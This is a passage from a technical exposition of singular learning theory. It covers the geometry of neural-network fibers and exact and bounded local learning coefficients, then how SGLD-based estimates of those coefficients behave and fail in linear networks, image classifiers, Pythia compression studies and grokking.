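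$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\big).$$

For the target $w = \tfrac12$, the fiber is a smooth curve and the area is about $2.8\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is also $\tfrac12$ but $m = 1$. In the earlier comparison of these two fibers, the tolerance was 0.01 in the product, or $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ in the loss, and there was eight times as much area around the zero function. The ratio is about 21 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only logarithmically.

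The logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin. The square where $|u|$ and $|v|$ are below 0.1 covers 1% of the large square but contains 18% of the low-loss area at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 69% at $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$.

### What the dimension of a fiber determines

Suppose the minimum-loss set is smooth near $\theta$ and has *codimension* $k$, meaning that its dimension is $d - k$. Close to the set, the excess loss is at most some constant $C$ times the squared distance to it. All parameters within distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon/C}$ therefore have excess loss below $\varepsilon$. These parameters fill a tube around the set, and the tube's volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. So the local learning coefficient satisfies

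$$\lambda \le \frac k2.$$

Equality holds if the loss is quadratic in every direction transverse to the set. Lau and colleagues call such models minimally singular. For squared error on $n$ training examples, the generic interpolating set has codimension $n$ and meets this condition, so the training loss has $\lambda = n/2$ however many parameters the network has.

Each continuous direction of built-in symmetry lowers this bound by $1/2$, which is a small effect for large networks. Under squared error, the ReLU classifier with 669,706 parameters and 1,024 rescaling directions has $\lambda \le 334{,}341$, compared with $d/2 = 334{,}853$.

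There is also a lower bound. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that if the function changes to first order in $s$ independent parameter directions, these directions contribute exactly $s/2$ to $\lambda$, and the remaining directions contribute the learning coefficient of a smaller residual problem. The residual part can't be negative. The number $s$ is the functional dimension, so for a target that the network can compute, at a smooth point of its fiber,

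$$\tfrac12(\text{functional dimension}) \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \tfrac12(\text{codimension of the fiber}).$$

This holds for networks that are analytic in their parameters, with squared error as the loss. If the functional dimension is constant near $\theta$, the two bounds are equal and therefore determine $\lambda$.

When a fiber's codimension differs from the functional dimension, dimension alone doesn't determine $\lambda$. For example, a linear network with two layers that share one weight computes $f(x) = w^2x$. The fiber of the zero function is the single point $w = 0$, so its codimension is 1, but the derivative of $w^2$ is zero there, so the functional dimension is 0. The loss is proportional to $w^4$, and $w^4 \le \varepsilon$ means $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$, halfway between the bounds of 0 and $\tfrac12$. For the target $f(x) = x$, the fiber consists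 of two points, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the interval of low-loss weights around $w = 0$ for the zero function is about 100 times as long as the two intervals around $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ combined for the target $f(x) = x$.

A fiber can also have different learning coefficients on different smooth pieces of the same dimension. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = ba^rx^r$, a network with one hidden unit and the activation $z^r$. The fiber of the zero function consists of the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. The loss is proportional to $b^2a^{2r}$, so away from the crossing, $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ on the line $b = 0$ and $1/(2r)$ on the line $a = 0$. For $r \ge 2$ the volume therefore concentrates around $a = 0$.

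Lau and colleagues construct a loss for which an isolated minimum has more low-loss area around it than a line of minima. The loss is $r^8(x-1)^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the parameters and $r$ is the distance from the origin, so the minimum-loss set consists of the line $x = 1$ and the origin. On the line, the loss is quadratic in one transverse direction, which gives $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Near the origin, the loss is approximately $r^8$, so the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $r^2 = \varepsilon^{1/4}$. This gives $\lambda = \tfrac14$, whereas a dimension count would give $\lambda = 1$. Because the origin has the smaller $\lambda$, it has more low-loss area around it than the line when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

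### A linear network with 2×2 matrices

The linear network $f(x) = UV^\top x$, where $U$ and $V$ are $2\times2$ matrices, has eight parameters. For a target matrix $M$ and suitably scaled inputs, the loss is $\|UV^\top - M\|^2$. The learning coefficient depends on the rank of $M$.

| Rank of target | Pieces of the fiber | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one orbit of dimension 4 | 2 | 1 |
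| 1 | two pieces of dimension 4, which cross | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | one piece of dimension 5, two of dimension 4 | 3/2 | 1 |

At rank 2, both factors must be invertible. The fiber is then an orbit of the four-dimensional group of invertible $2\times2$ matrices, and the product $UV^\top$ changes to first order in four independent directions. Both bounds give $\lambda = 4/2 = 2$.

For rank 1, take the target $M$ with a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. Since $\det U\cdot\det V = \det M = 0$, at least one factor is singular. One piece of the fiber contains the points where $U$ is invertible. $U$ determines $V$ there, so this piece has four dimensions, one for each entry of $U$. The other piece contains the points where $V$ is invertible and determines $U$, so it also has four dimensions. The two pieces cross where both factors have rank 1.

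To find $\lambda$ at the crossing, suppose that three entries of $UV^\top$ already match the target exactly and that the lower right entry is off by $e$. The determinant of the product is then $e$, so

$$e = \det U\cdot\det V.$$

Near $U = V = M$, the two determinants can vary independently of each other and of the other three errors. Those three errors contribute $3/2$ to the learning coefficient. The last error has the same form as the earlier cross $uv = 0$, so it contributes $\tfrac12$ with multiplicity 2. In total, $\lambda = 2$ and $m = 2$.

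At rank 0, the product is zero. If $U = 0$, then $V$ is free, which gives a piece of dimension 4, and likewise if $V = 0$. Both factors can also have rank 1 if $U$ maps the image of $V^\top$ to zero. Choosing such a $U$ takes three parameters and choosing a compatible $V$ takes two, so this piece has dimension 5 and codimension 3. The functional dimension at these points is also 3, so $\lambda = 3/2$.

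That leaves the points where the pieces meet, including the origin, which could in principle have an even smaller value. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe solved the general problem in 2005. Let the target be a $p\times q$ matrix of rank $\rho$ and let the network have $h$ hidden units. In the form that Ferry and colleagues give, the result is

$$\lambda = \tfrac12\min_{s}\big[(p+q)\rho-\rho^2+s(p-\rho)+(q-\rho-s)(h-\rho-s)\big],$$

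where $s$ runs over whole numbers from 0 to $\min\{q,h\}-\rho$. The multiplicity is 2 if two values of $s$ attain the minimum and 1 otherwise. For $p = q = h = 2$ and $\rho = 0$, the bracket is 4, 3 and 4 for $s = 0, 1, 2$, which confirms $\lambda = 3/2$. For $\rho = 1$, both $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ give 4, which confirms $\lambda = 2$ and $m = 2$. For $\rho = 2$, the only value is 4.

The bracket is the codimension of the part of the fiber where the first layer's matrix has rank $\rho + s$. For linear networks with one hidden layer, $\lambda$ is therefore half the codimension of the largest piece of the fiber, so the fiber's dimension determines the exponent.

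A larger example is a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on a $768\times768$ weight matrix. The adapter has 24,576 parameters, so $d/2 = 12{,}288$. If the best update has rank 16, the formula gives $\lambda = 12{,}160$, which is lower than $d/2$ by 128, half of the 256 redundant directions. If the best update is zero, the largest piece of the fiber consists of pairs of rank-8 factors, and $\lambda$ is 6,112.

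These values assume that the data can distinguish any two low-rank updates. But an adapter is part of a larger frozen network, and some updates may not change that network's output. Ferry and colleagues study this by linearizing a frozen network with a single output. They prove that the 2005 formula still holds if no two possible updates give the same outputs. Otherwise the minimum-loss set grows, and a point where the update has a different rank from the true one can determine $\lambda$. In their experiments with multilayer perceptrons and transformers, the answer depended strongly on the layer.

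### Free energy and generalization

The learning coefficient has its clearest meaning in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density $\varphi(\theta)$, observes $n$ examples and assigns each parameter vector a posterior density proportional to $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. The *free energy* is the negative logarithm of the total,

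$$F_n = -\log\int e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Restricting the integral to a region gives that region's free energy, and regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability.

Parameters whose excess loss is much greater than $1/n$ contribute little because of the exponential, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(\theta_0)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, where $\theta_0$ is an optimal parameter vector. Taking the negative logarithm and using the volume law gives

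$$F_n = nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_P(1),$$

where the last term remains bounded in probability as $n$ grows. Watanabe proved this result, which is central to *singular learning theory*, the theory he developed for models with redundant parameters. For an ordinary minimum, $\lambda = d/2$ and the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

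Watanabe also proved that the expected generalization error is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

if the model contains the true distribution. Here $G_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the truth and the learner's prediction. The prediction is an average over the whole posterior, so the formula doesn't describe a single trained network.

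Both theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a probability model. Squared error qualifies if the noise is Gaussian with known variance.
- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameters lie in a bounded, closed region, and the prior is positive at the optimal parameters.
- The log-likelihood is analytic in the parameters.
- Write $f$ for the log-likelihood of an example under an optimal parameter vector minus its log-likelihood under $\theta$. The mean of $f^2$ must be at most a constant times the mean of $f$.

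Graziani verifies all of these conditions for polynomial networks with Gaussian noise. ReLU networks don't satisfy the analyticity condition in general, so they need separate treatment.

Urdshals and colleagues also interpret the $\lambda\log n$ term as the length of a model's description. With $n$ examples, it makes sense to specify a model only to within a loss of about $1/n$. If a code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more parameter volume, the description length is about $-\log V(1/n)$, or $\lambda\log n$ to leading order. Doubling the data therefore adds about $\lambda$ bits, which is half a bit per parameter at an ordinary minimum and less at a degenerate one.

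### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose two regions of parameter space contain solutions $A$ and $B$. Solution $A$ has the lower loss, by 0.001 per example, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. Apart from the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when

$$0.001\,n = 5\log n,$$

which happens near $n = 54{,}500$. With 10,000 examples, the loss favors $A$ by 10 and the learning coefficient favors $B$ by 46, so the posterior prefers $B$ by more than $10^{15}$ to one. With 100,000 examples, the terms are 100 and 58, and it prefers $A$ by more than $10^{18}$ to one. The bounded terms can move the crossing. If they differed by 5, it would shift by about 5,500 examples.

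The Bayesian preference for a low $\lambda$ is thus decisive between solutions of equal loss, but any fixed difference in loss eventually overrides it. If the inputs cover the whole input space and the network can compute the target, every other function has a higher expected loss and loses in the end. A simpler but slightly wrong function can win only while data are limited. Where the data leave part of the input space uncovered, several functions can have exactly the minimum loss. Their fibers then all belong to the minimum-loss set, and the one with the smallest $\lambda$ gains posterior probability without limit as $n$ grows. (Whether SGD shares this preference is a separate question.)

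Using free energy to choose a model also involves a circularity. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) illustrates this with linear networks of limited rank, where the correct penalty depends on the rank of the true matrix, which is what one is trying to find out.

### Exact values and bounds from 2026

For most networks nobody knows $\lambda$ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling nearby parameters. Several results from 2026 add to the cases where theory gives an answer.

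Graziani's main theorem concerns polynomial networks and functions that no degenerate parameters can compute or approximate. Let $d'$ be the number of parameters minus the number of continuous symmetry directions. If every parameter vector in the fiber has functional dimension $d'$, then $\lambda = d'/2$ and $m = 1$. This holds even at some functions where the neuromanifold is singular, for example because it crosses itself. The learning coefficient depends only on how the function varies near each parameter vector, which doesn't change when the images of distant parameters cross.

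If the functional dimension drops to $r < d'$ at some parameter vector inside the allowed region, Graziani proves that

$$\lambda \le \frac{d'+r}{4} < \frac{d'}{2}.$$

The bound follows from the decomposition into first-order and residual directions. The $r$ first-order directions contribute $r/2$. In the other $d'-r$ directions, the loss rises at most like a fourth power, so each contributes at most $\tfrac14$.

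Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) show in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* that if the activation is a sufficiently high power $z^r$, such drops occur exactly at parameters with an inactive or redundant unit. For three layers of weights and a maximum width of 10, the proof requires $r$ above 72,900.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the local $\lambda$ of any polynomial loss with two parameters. The algorithm marks a point $(a,b)$ for every term $x^ay^b$, adds all points above and to the right of the marked ones, and takes the convex hull. If the coordinates are suitable and the diagonal enters this shape at $(\delta,\delta)$, then $\lambda = 1/\delta$.

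For the loss $(x-y)^2$, the rule gives the correct $\lambda$ only after a change of coordinates. The original terms are $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, so the diagonal enters at $(1,1)$ and the rule gives $\lambda = 1$. The correct value is $\tfrac12$, because the loss is zero along the whole line $x = y$. With $z = x - y$ as a coordinate, the loss is $z^2$, the diagonal enters at $(2,2)$, and the rule gives $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Earlier methods could require infinitely many such changes, whereas the new algorithm always stops.

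Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to polynomial networks with repeated weights and found that $\lambda$ can decrease as layers are added. The simplest example is a linear chain of $\ell$ layers that share one weight, $f(x) = w^\ell x$, where $\lambda = 1/(2\ell)$ for the target zero.

The largest departures from parameter counting occur when many hidden units are redundant. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, bounds $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an analytic activation that is zero at zero. The bound works like a shopping problem:

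- The budget is the number of incoming weights of the redundant units.
- The number of items to buy is at most the number of their outgoing weights.
- The prices are the powers that appear in the activation's Taylor series. For tanh, these are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
- The stock at each price is the number of monomials of that degree in the inputs, times the number of outputs.

We get an upper bound on $2\lambda$ by buying the cheapest items first, with fractions allowed, and then adding the number of weights attached to the units needed for the target.

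Consider a tanh network with one input, one output, 100 hidden units and the target zero. All 100 units are redundant, and the bound on $2\lambda$ is the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to 100. Since $1 + 3 + \dots + 19 = 100$ has ten terms, $2\lambda \le 10$, or $\lambda \le 5$. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) quotes an exact formula for this case, which also gives 5. The network has 200 parameters, so $d/2 = 100$. The fiber has codimension 100, which lowers the bound only to 50. The further drop to 5 comes from points where all the incoming weights are zero. Even where the fiber is smooth there, the function changes to first order in only one parameter direction, and in the other 99 transverse directions the loss rises more slowly than quadratically.

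A direct calculation shows how this happens. When the network $\sum_i a_i\tanh(b_ix)$ is expanded in powers of $x$, the coefficient of $x^{2j-1}$ is $\sum_i a_ib_i^{2j-1}$, up to a constant. Restricting every $|b_i|$ to at most $t = \varepsilon^{1/40}$ multiplies the volume by $t^{100} = \varepsilon^{2.5}$. To bring the loss below about $\varepsilon$, each coefficient has to be at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the restriction already makes the eleventh and later coefficients that small. Reducing the $j$-th of the first ten from its natural size $t^{2j-1}$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ multiplies the volume by a further $\varepsilon^{1/2-(2j-1)/40}$. These ten exponents add up to another 2.5, so the total exponent is 5.

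Kurumadani's bound isn't always exact. For the $2\times2$ linear network with target zero, it gives $\lambda \le 2$, while the true value is $3/2$.

Watanabe extends the tanh calculation to several inputs and outputs, again with the target zero, and compares two ways of learning. If the incoming weights stay fixed at random values and only the outgoing weights learn, the model is ordinary and $\lambda$ is half the number of outgoing weights. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, its expected generalization error is about $500{,}000/n$. If both layers learn, the number of trainable weights doubles, but the error is at most about $13{,}737/n$. With one output and many inputs, however, the upper bound is no better than the fixed-weight value. The comparison also covers only the error that redundant units add, because the zero function needs no hidden units.

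All these exponents describe the limit as the excess loss $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and wide networks may be far from that limit. In the 100-unit example, the calculation relies on incoming weights much smaller than 1, but $\varepsilon^{1/40}$ is still 0.56 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$. It falls to 0.1 only when $\varepsilon = 10^{-40}$, which corresponds to about $10^{40}$ training examples.

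## Estimated learning coefficients of trained networks

Sampling can estimate a trained network's learning coefficient because of a link between volume and average loss. Suppose the low-loss volume near the trained weights $\theta^*$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and draw parameters near $\theta^*$ with density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(\theta)}$. The excess loss of these draws then has density proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, and its mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the mean excess loss by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$:

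$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta^*)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A smaller $\beta$ lets the draws spread to higher losses. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made this practical for large networks with a sampler that costs about as much per step as ordinary training:

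1. Start at the trained weights $\theta^*$ and record their loss.
2. Pick a random minibatch of examples, compute the gradient $g_t$ of its average loss, and take the step
$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\big[n\beta\,g_t + \gamma(\theta_t-\theta^*)\big] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta.$$
3. Repeat this for thousands of steps and discard the early ones.
4. Average the minibatch losses over the remaining steps, subtract the starting loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

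The first term in the brackets moves the weights toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward their starting values, and the noise spreads them out. Without the second term, this is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a standard sampling method. With a million examples and $\beta = 1/\log n$, the factor $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average loss 0.01 above the starting loss gives an estimate of about 720.

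### What each setting does

The strength of the pull, $\gamma$, keeps the samples local. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* sets it so that the samples cover the region around one minimum without reaching its neighbors, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. But $\gamma$ also affects which directions count. In a direction where the excess loss is $az^2$, a chain that has run long enough contributes

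$$\frac12\cdot\frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to the correct value of $\tfrac12$ if the curvature $a$ is far above $\gamma/(2n\beta)$, and close to zero if $a$ is far below it. For a million examples and $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is about $7\times10^{-6}$. The estimator can't distinguish a direction that is exactly flat from one whose curvature is well below the threshold.

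The product $n\beta$ sets the range of losses that the samples cover. Watanabe proved in 2013 that with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$, the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large $n$, provided that his theory's assumptions hold and the samples come from the correct distribution. For finite $n$, the estimate describes the volume at an excess loss of about $\lambda\log n/n$, which can be far from the limit that defines $\lambda$. In the earlier example of 100 tanh units, $\lambda = 5$ describes the volume at losses around $10^{-40}$. With a million data points, the estimate would describe the volume at a loss of roughly $10^{-4}$, so it need not equal 5.

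Multiplicity also affects estimates of $\lambda$ at finite $n$. For $f(x) = uvx$ with target zero and loss $(uv)^2$, the true values are $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$. A perfect sampler confined to the square $|u|, |v| \le 1$ would give an estimate of about 0.42 at $n = 10^6$, because the logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate by a term that shrinks only like $1/\log n$.

Researchers don't always set $n$ to the size of the training set; *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* uses the batch size. Reducing $n$ from a million to a thousand lowers $n\beta$ from 72,000 to 145, so estimates from different papers can refer to very different losses even for similar networks.

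### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the standard test because their learning coefficients are known. In 2024, Aoyagi extended the formula from two layers to any depth. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Their estimates followed the formula closely across this range. The estimates were just as accurate for weights found by SGD, although the estimator then reuses the training data.

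Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient anywhere in the minimum-loss set, so, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, it is only a lower bound at the random minima in this test. In their own benchmark, they compute the exact value at each point, using both "special" points, where the coefficient is smallest, and "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. At the special points, each layer's matrix has the same rank as the target. For two $2\times2$ layers and a target of rank 1, these are the points where the two pieces of the fiber cross.

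They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters, using a million examples and 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%. Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes on networks of 10 million parameters. Two adaptive samplers, which scale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They also ranked networks correctly more often, and a correct ranking is enough for many applications.

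In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD estimated the learning coefficient $\lambda$ accurately at generic minima but underestimated it at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. The exact calculation at generic minima is infeasible for larger networks, so nobody knows whether the same errors occur in them. Estimates for two networks could therefore differ because of differences in the sampler's error as well as in $\lambda$.

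Deep linear networks are also an easy case because their learning coefficient is always half the local codimension of the fiber. In nonlinear networks, such as the one with 100 tanh units, the coefficient can be much smaller than that. Accurate estimates for linear networks therefore don't show that the estimator can detect this stronger kind of degeneracy.

The sampler gives good results on the deep linear network benchmark, but there is no proof that it works even for these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. For $N \ge 2$ its gradient grows faster than the usual convergence theorems allow, and related results show that Langevin samplers can diverge under such growth. Watanabe's theorem also requires a bounded region, and the pull toward $\theta^*$ doesn't confine the samples to one.

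### How estimates go wrong

A chain starts at $\theta^*$, where the excess loss is zero, and needs time to spread out. If it stops early, the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues recommend running it until the loss levels off, because the estimate can be far too low even if the loss is rising only slowly.

By a rough calculation, a chain takes about $1/[\eta(2n\beta a+\gamma)]$ steps to settle in a direction with curvature $a$. The runs with 100 million parameters used $\eta = 2\times10^{-8}$, $\gamma = 1$ and 50,000 steps, which is too few for the chains to settle in directions with curvature below about 0.007. In a completely flat direction, the noise would move a weight by about 0.03 over the whole run, while the pull from $\gamma$ would allow a spread of 1. How far the samples travel in such a direction therefore depends far more on the chain length than on $\gamma$. Hitchcock and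 Hoogland identify which region these chains effectively explore as a central open issue.

Larger steps would help, but they cause numerical errors that make the estimate too high or make the chain diverge. To detect this, Lau and colleagues compute how often a corrected version of the sampler would accept its steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means the steps are too large. (They advise increasing the step size in that case, which contradicts their explanation of the check.) RMSProp scaling makes bad step sizes easier to notice. On a four-layer attention-only transformer, SGLD with this scaling failed visibly when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

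The formula also assumes that $\theta^*$ is a minimum. If it isn't, the chain can drift to a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. With a million examples, a starting loss 0.001 above a nearby minimum lowers the estimate by about 72 if the chain reaches that minimum. A larger $\gamma$ can prevent the drift, but if $\gamma$ is too large, the loss has little effect on the samples.

Two points in the same fiber can need very different sampler settings. The true $\lambda$ doesn't change under a smooth change of coordinates, but the sampler's noise and pull depend on ordinary distance between weights. For $f(x) = uvx$ and target 1, the loss is 5,000 times as steep near $(100, 0.01)$ as near $(1,1)$, so a stable step has to be about 5,000 times as small. Lau and colleagues rescaled layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed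 the same up to sampling error. But they had to rescale the sampler's steps by hand, using each layer's known factor.

### Image classifiers and training settings

Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. It has 1,863,690 parameters, so a nondegenerate minimum would have $\lambda = 931{,}845$. Across 80 training runs, the estimates of $\lambda$ were around 1,000. Training with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to favor regions of low free energy, gave lower estimates than SGD.

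They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 while varying one training setting at a time. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave lower learning coefficient estimates and better test accuracy. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs, so these differences couldn't have been seen from the loss alone.

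The pattern was consistent, but nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18. Each comparison also used the same sampler settings for all networks, although the right step size depends on the loss around each network. Drift toward lower loss is a smaller concern here because cross-entropy can't go below zero. With 50,000 examples and a training loss of 0.001, drift can change the estimate by at most about 5.

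This concern is larger in a companion experiment, which penalized large weights during training and found that stronger penalties gave lower estimates. The sampler used the loss without the penalty. The trained weights minimize the penalized loss, so the chain may have moved to weights with a lower unpenalized loss. This would lower the estimates most for the networks with the strongest penalties, matching the reported pattern.

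### Compression of language models

Since $\lambda\log n$ is the leading term in a model's description length, models with a smaller $\lambda$ should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They measured how much they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Their methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

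Checkpoints with larger estimates were generally less compressible. For quantization, the estimate was linearly related to the number of bits over a large part of training. This is useful support for the estimates at a scale where the true $\lambda$ is unknown, because compression doesn't depend on whether a sampling chain has converged.

The relation isn't mathematically necessary. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code with the predicted length exists, but quantization rounds the weights instead of using that code. If every curvature became four times as large, rounding would need one more bit per weight to keep the same loss. An ideal estimate of the learning coefficient would stay the same, provided that every direction already counted in full. The observed relation therefore reflects how trained Pythia models differ from each other, but it doesn't identify the reason, because both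 measurements depend on how much the same loss rises when the weights change.

A small coefficient also doesn't have to mean a simple function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is $\tfrac12$ for the identity and $\tfrac1{16}$ for the lookup table. If the squared distance between the two functions is 1, the interval of weights with loss below $10^{-8}$ is about 25,000 times as long for the lookup table. The coefficient measures how precisely this particular model has to set its parameters. Lau and colleagues suspect that neural networks are less arbitrary, since their weights define the computation itself, but they leave this as an open question.

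### Stages in training and grokking

Estimates at successive checkpoints can show changes that are hard to see in the loss. Lau and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a small ReLU network in which the loss fell in steps while the estimated coefficient rose in steps. This fits the tradeoff between loss and degeneracy described in the previous section. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several studies, including *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), in which changes in the estimate coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behavior. According to Lau and colleagues, an earlier version of this work detected transitions in how transformers learn to use information from their context.

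In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated learning coefficients for individual parts of a two-layer attention-only transformer during training. For each attention head, they sampled only that head's weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. The heads' coefficients separated as the heads took on different roles. Such curves depend on the sampler, however. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked heads in their four-layer transformer and got consistent curves with RMSProp scaling but not with plain SGLD.

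The curve can also rise because of estimation error. Early in training, the weights are far from a minimum and the sampler can reduce the loss, which lowers the estimate. As training approaches a minimum, this error shrinks and the estimate rises, even if the true coefficients of the nearby minima are all equal. A sudden change that coincides with a new behavior is harder to explain by this error, but the coincidence doesn't establish the claim in the 2025 paper's title that degeneracy drives the change.

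In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. A natural explanation is that it first memorizes the examples and then finds a general solution with a smaller learning coefficient. Urdshals and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of compression, where memorization uses a large fraction of the weights and a general solution uses fewer. If this explanation is right, the estimated coefficient should fall around the time test accuracy rises.

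This prediction is difficult to test because the estimate of $\lambda$ depends on the choice of data. The theory defines $\lambda$ through the expected loss on new data, but a network that has only memorized its training examples isn't near a minimum of that loss, so an estimate on test data can be negative. An estimate on the training data avoids this problem but measures only how tightly those examples constrain the weights.

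The estimated learning coefficient can also fall because the network's outputs grow, which is unrelated to generalization. For a single example with logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the output is 0.0066 when the output is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10. Doubling a classifier's outputs therefore leaves its predicted classes unchanged but can make the loss much flatter. Researchers studying grokking would have to rule out output growth before attributing a falling estimate to a simpler solution.

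### Redundant parameters or an insensitive loss

A low estimate can thus arise because many parameter changes leave the function unchanged, or nearly so, which is a property of the realization map. It can also arise because the function changes in ways that don't affect the measured loss, owing to the choice of loss function or dataset. For example, in $f(x) = uvx$ with squared error and target 1, the minimum at $(u,v) = (1,1)$ has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ if the only training input is 1 and $\lambda = 0$ if it is 0, although the weights, the function and its fiber are the same. A more realistic example is a ReLU unit that never activates on the training images. Its outgoing weights don't affect the training loss, but they may affect the function on other inputs.

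For the MNIST network, a count of parameters suggests that the second source is much more important. The 2,048 rescaling directions lower the largest possible coefficient by only 1,024. If half the units in each hidden layer were dead on every possible input, the remaining network would be the classifier with 669,706 parameters from the earlier sections. With squared error, inputs that cover the whole input space and no further hidden symmetries, that classifier would have a coefficient of at least 334,341, whereas the estimate for the MNIST network was about 1,000.

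The finite training set doesn't explain the gap either. Sixty thousand images with ten outputs impose up to 600,000 constraints, which could contribute as much as 300,000 to the learning coefficient. More of the gap probably comes from confident predictions, where cross-entropy is nearly flat, and from directions with too little curvature for the sampler to detect. The chains had only 400 steps of size $10^{-5}$, with $\gamma = 100$. If $n$ was 60,000, they didn't have time to equilibrate along directions with curvature below about 0.014.

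The deep linear experiments isolate the first source. Their loss is squared error, their inputs vary in every direction, and the network can compute the target, so the minimum-loss set is the fiber. The estimates for ResNet18 and the MNIST network can't separate the two sources. The correlation with compression can't separate them either, because both measurements use the same kind of loss.

One alternative is to measure how far a perturbed network's outputs move from the original's. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this for local volume, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions. The divergence is zero at the original weights, so they are a minimum even if training hasn't converged. This removes the dependence on the labels but only part of the insensitivity. If the original network is almost certain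 of one class, the divergence is nearly the same as the cross-entropy with that class as the label, and just as flat. The divergence also still depends on the chosen inputs.

Three estimates at the same weights, with the same $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, would better separate the effects of the loss and labels, the dataset, and the realization map. The first would use the training loss, the second the squared change in the raw outputs on the training inputs, and the third the same squared change on inputs covering the whole input space. Any difference between the first two would come from the loss and labels, and any difference between the last two from the dataset. A low third estimate would point to redundancy in the realization map, provided the chains had converged and the units of the outputs were comparable with those of the loss. For $f(x) = uvx$ at $(1,1)$, trained with squared error on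 the input 0 alone, the ideal values would be 0, 0 and $\tfrac12$, so the dataset would explain the whole difference.

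## Singular points in the set of functions, and smaller networks

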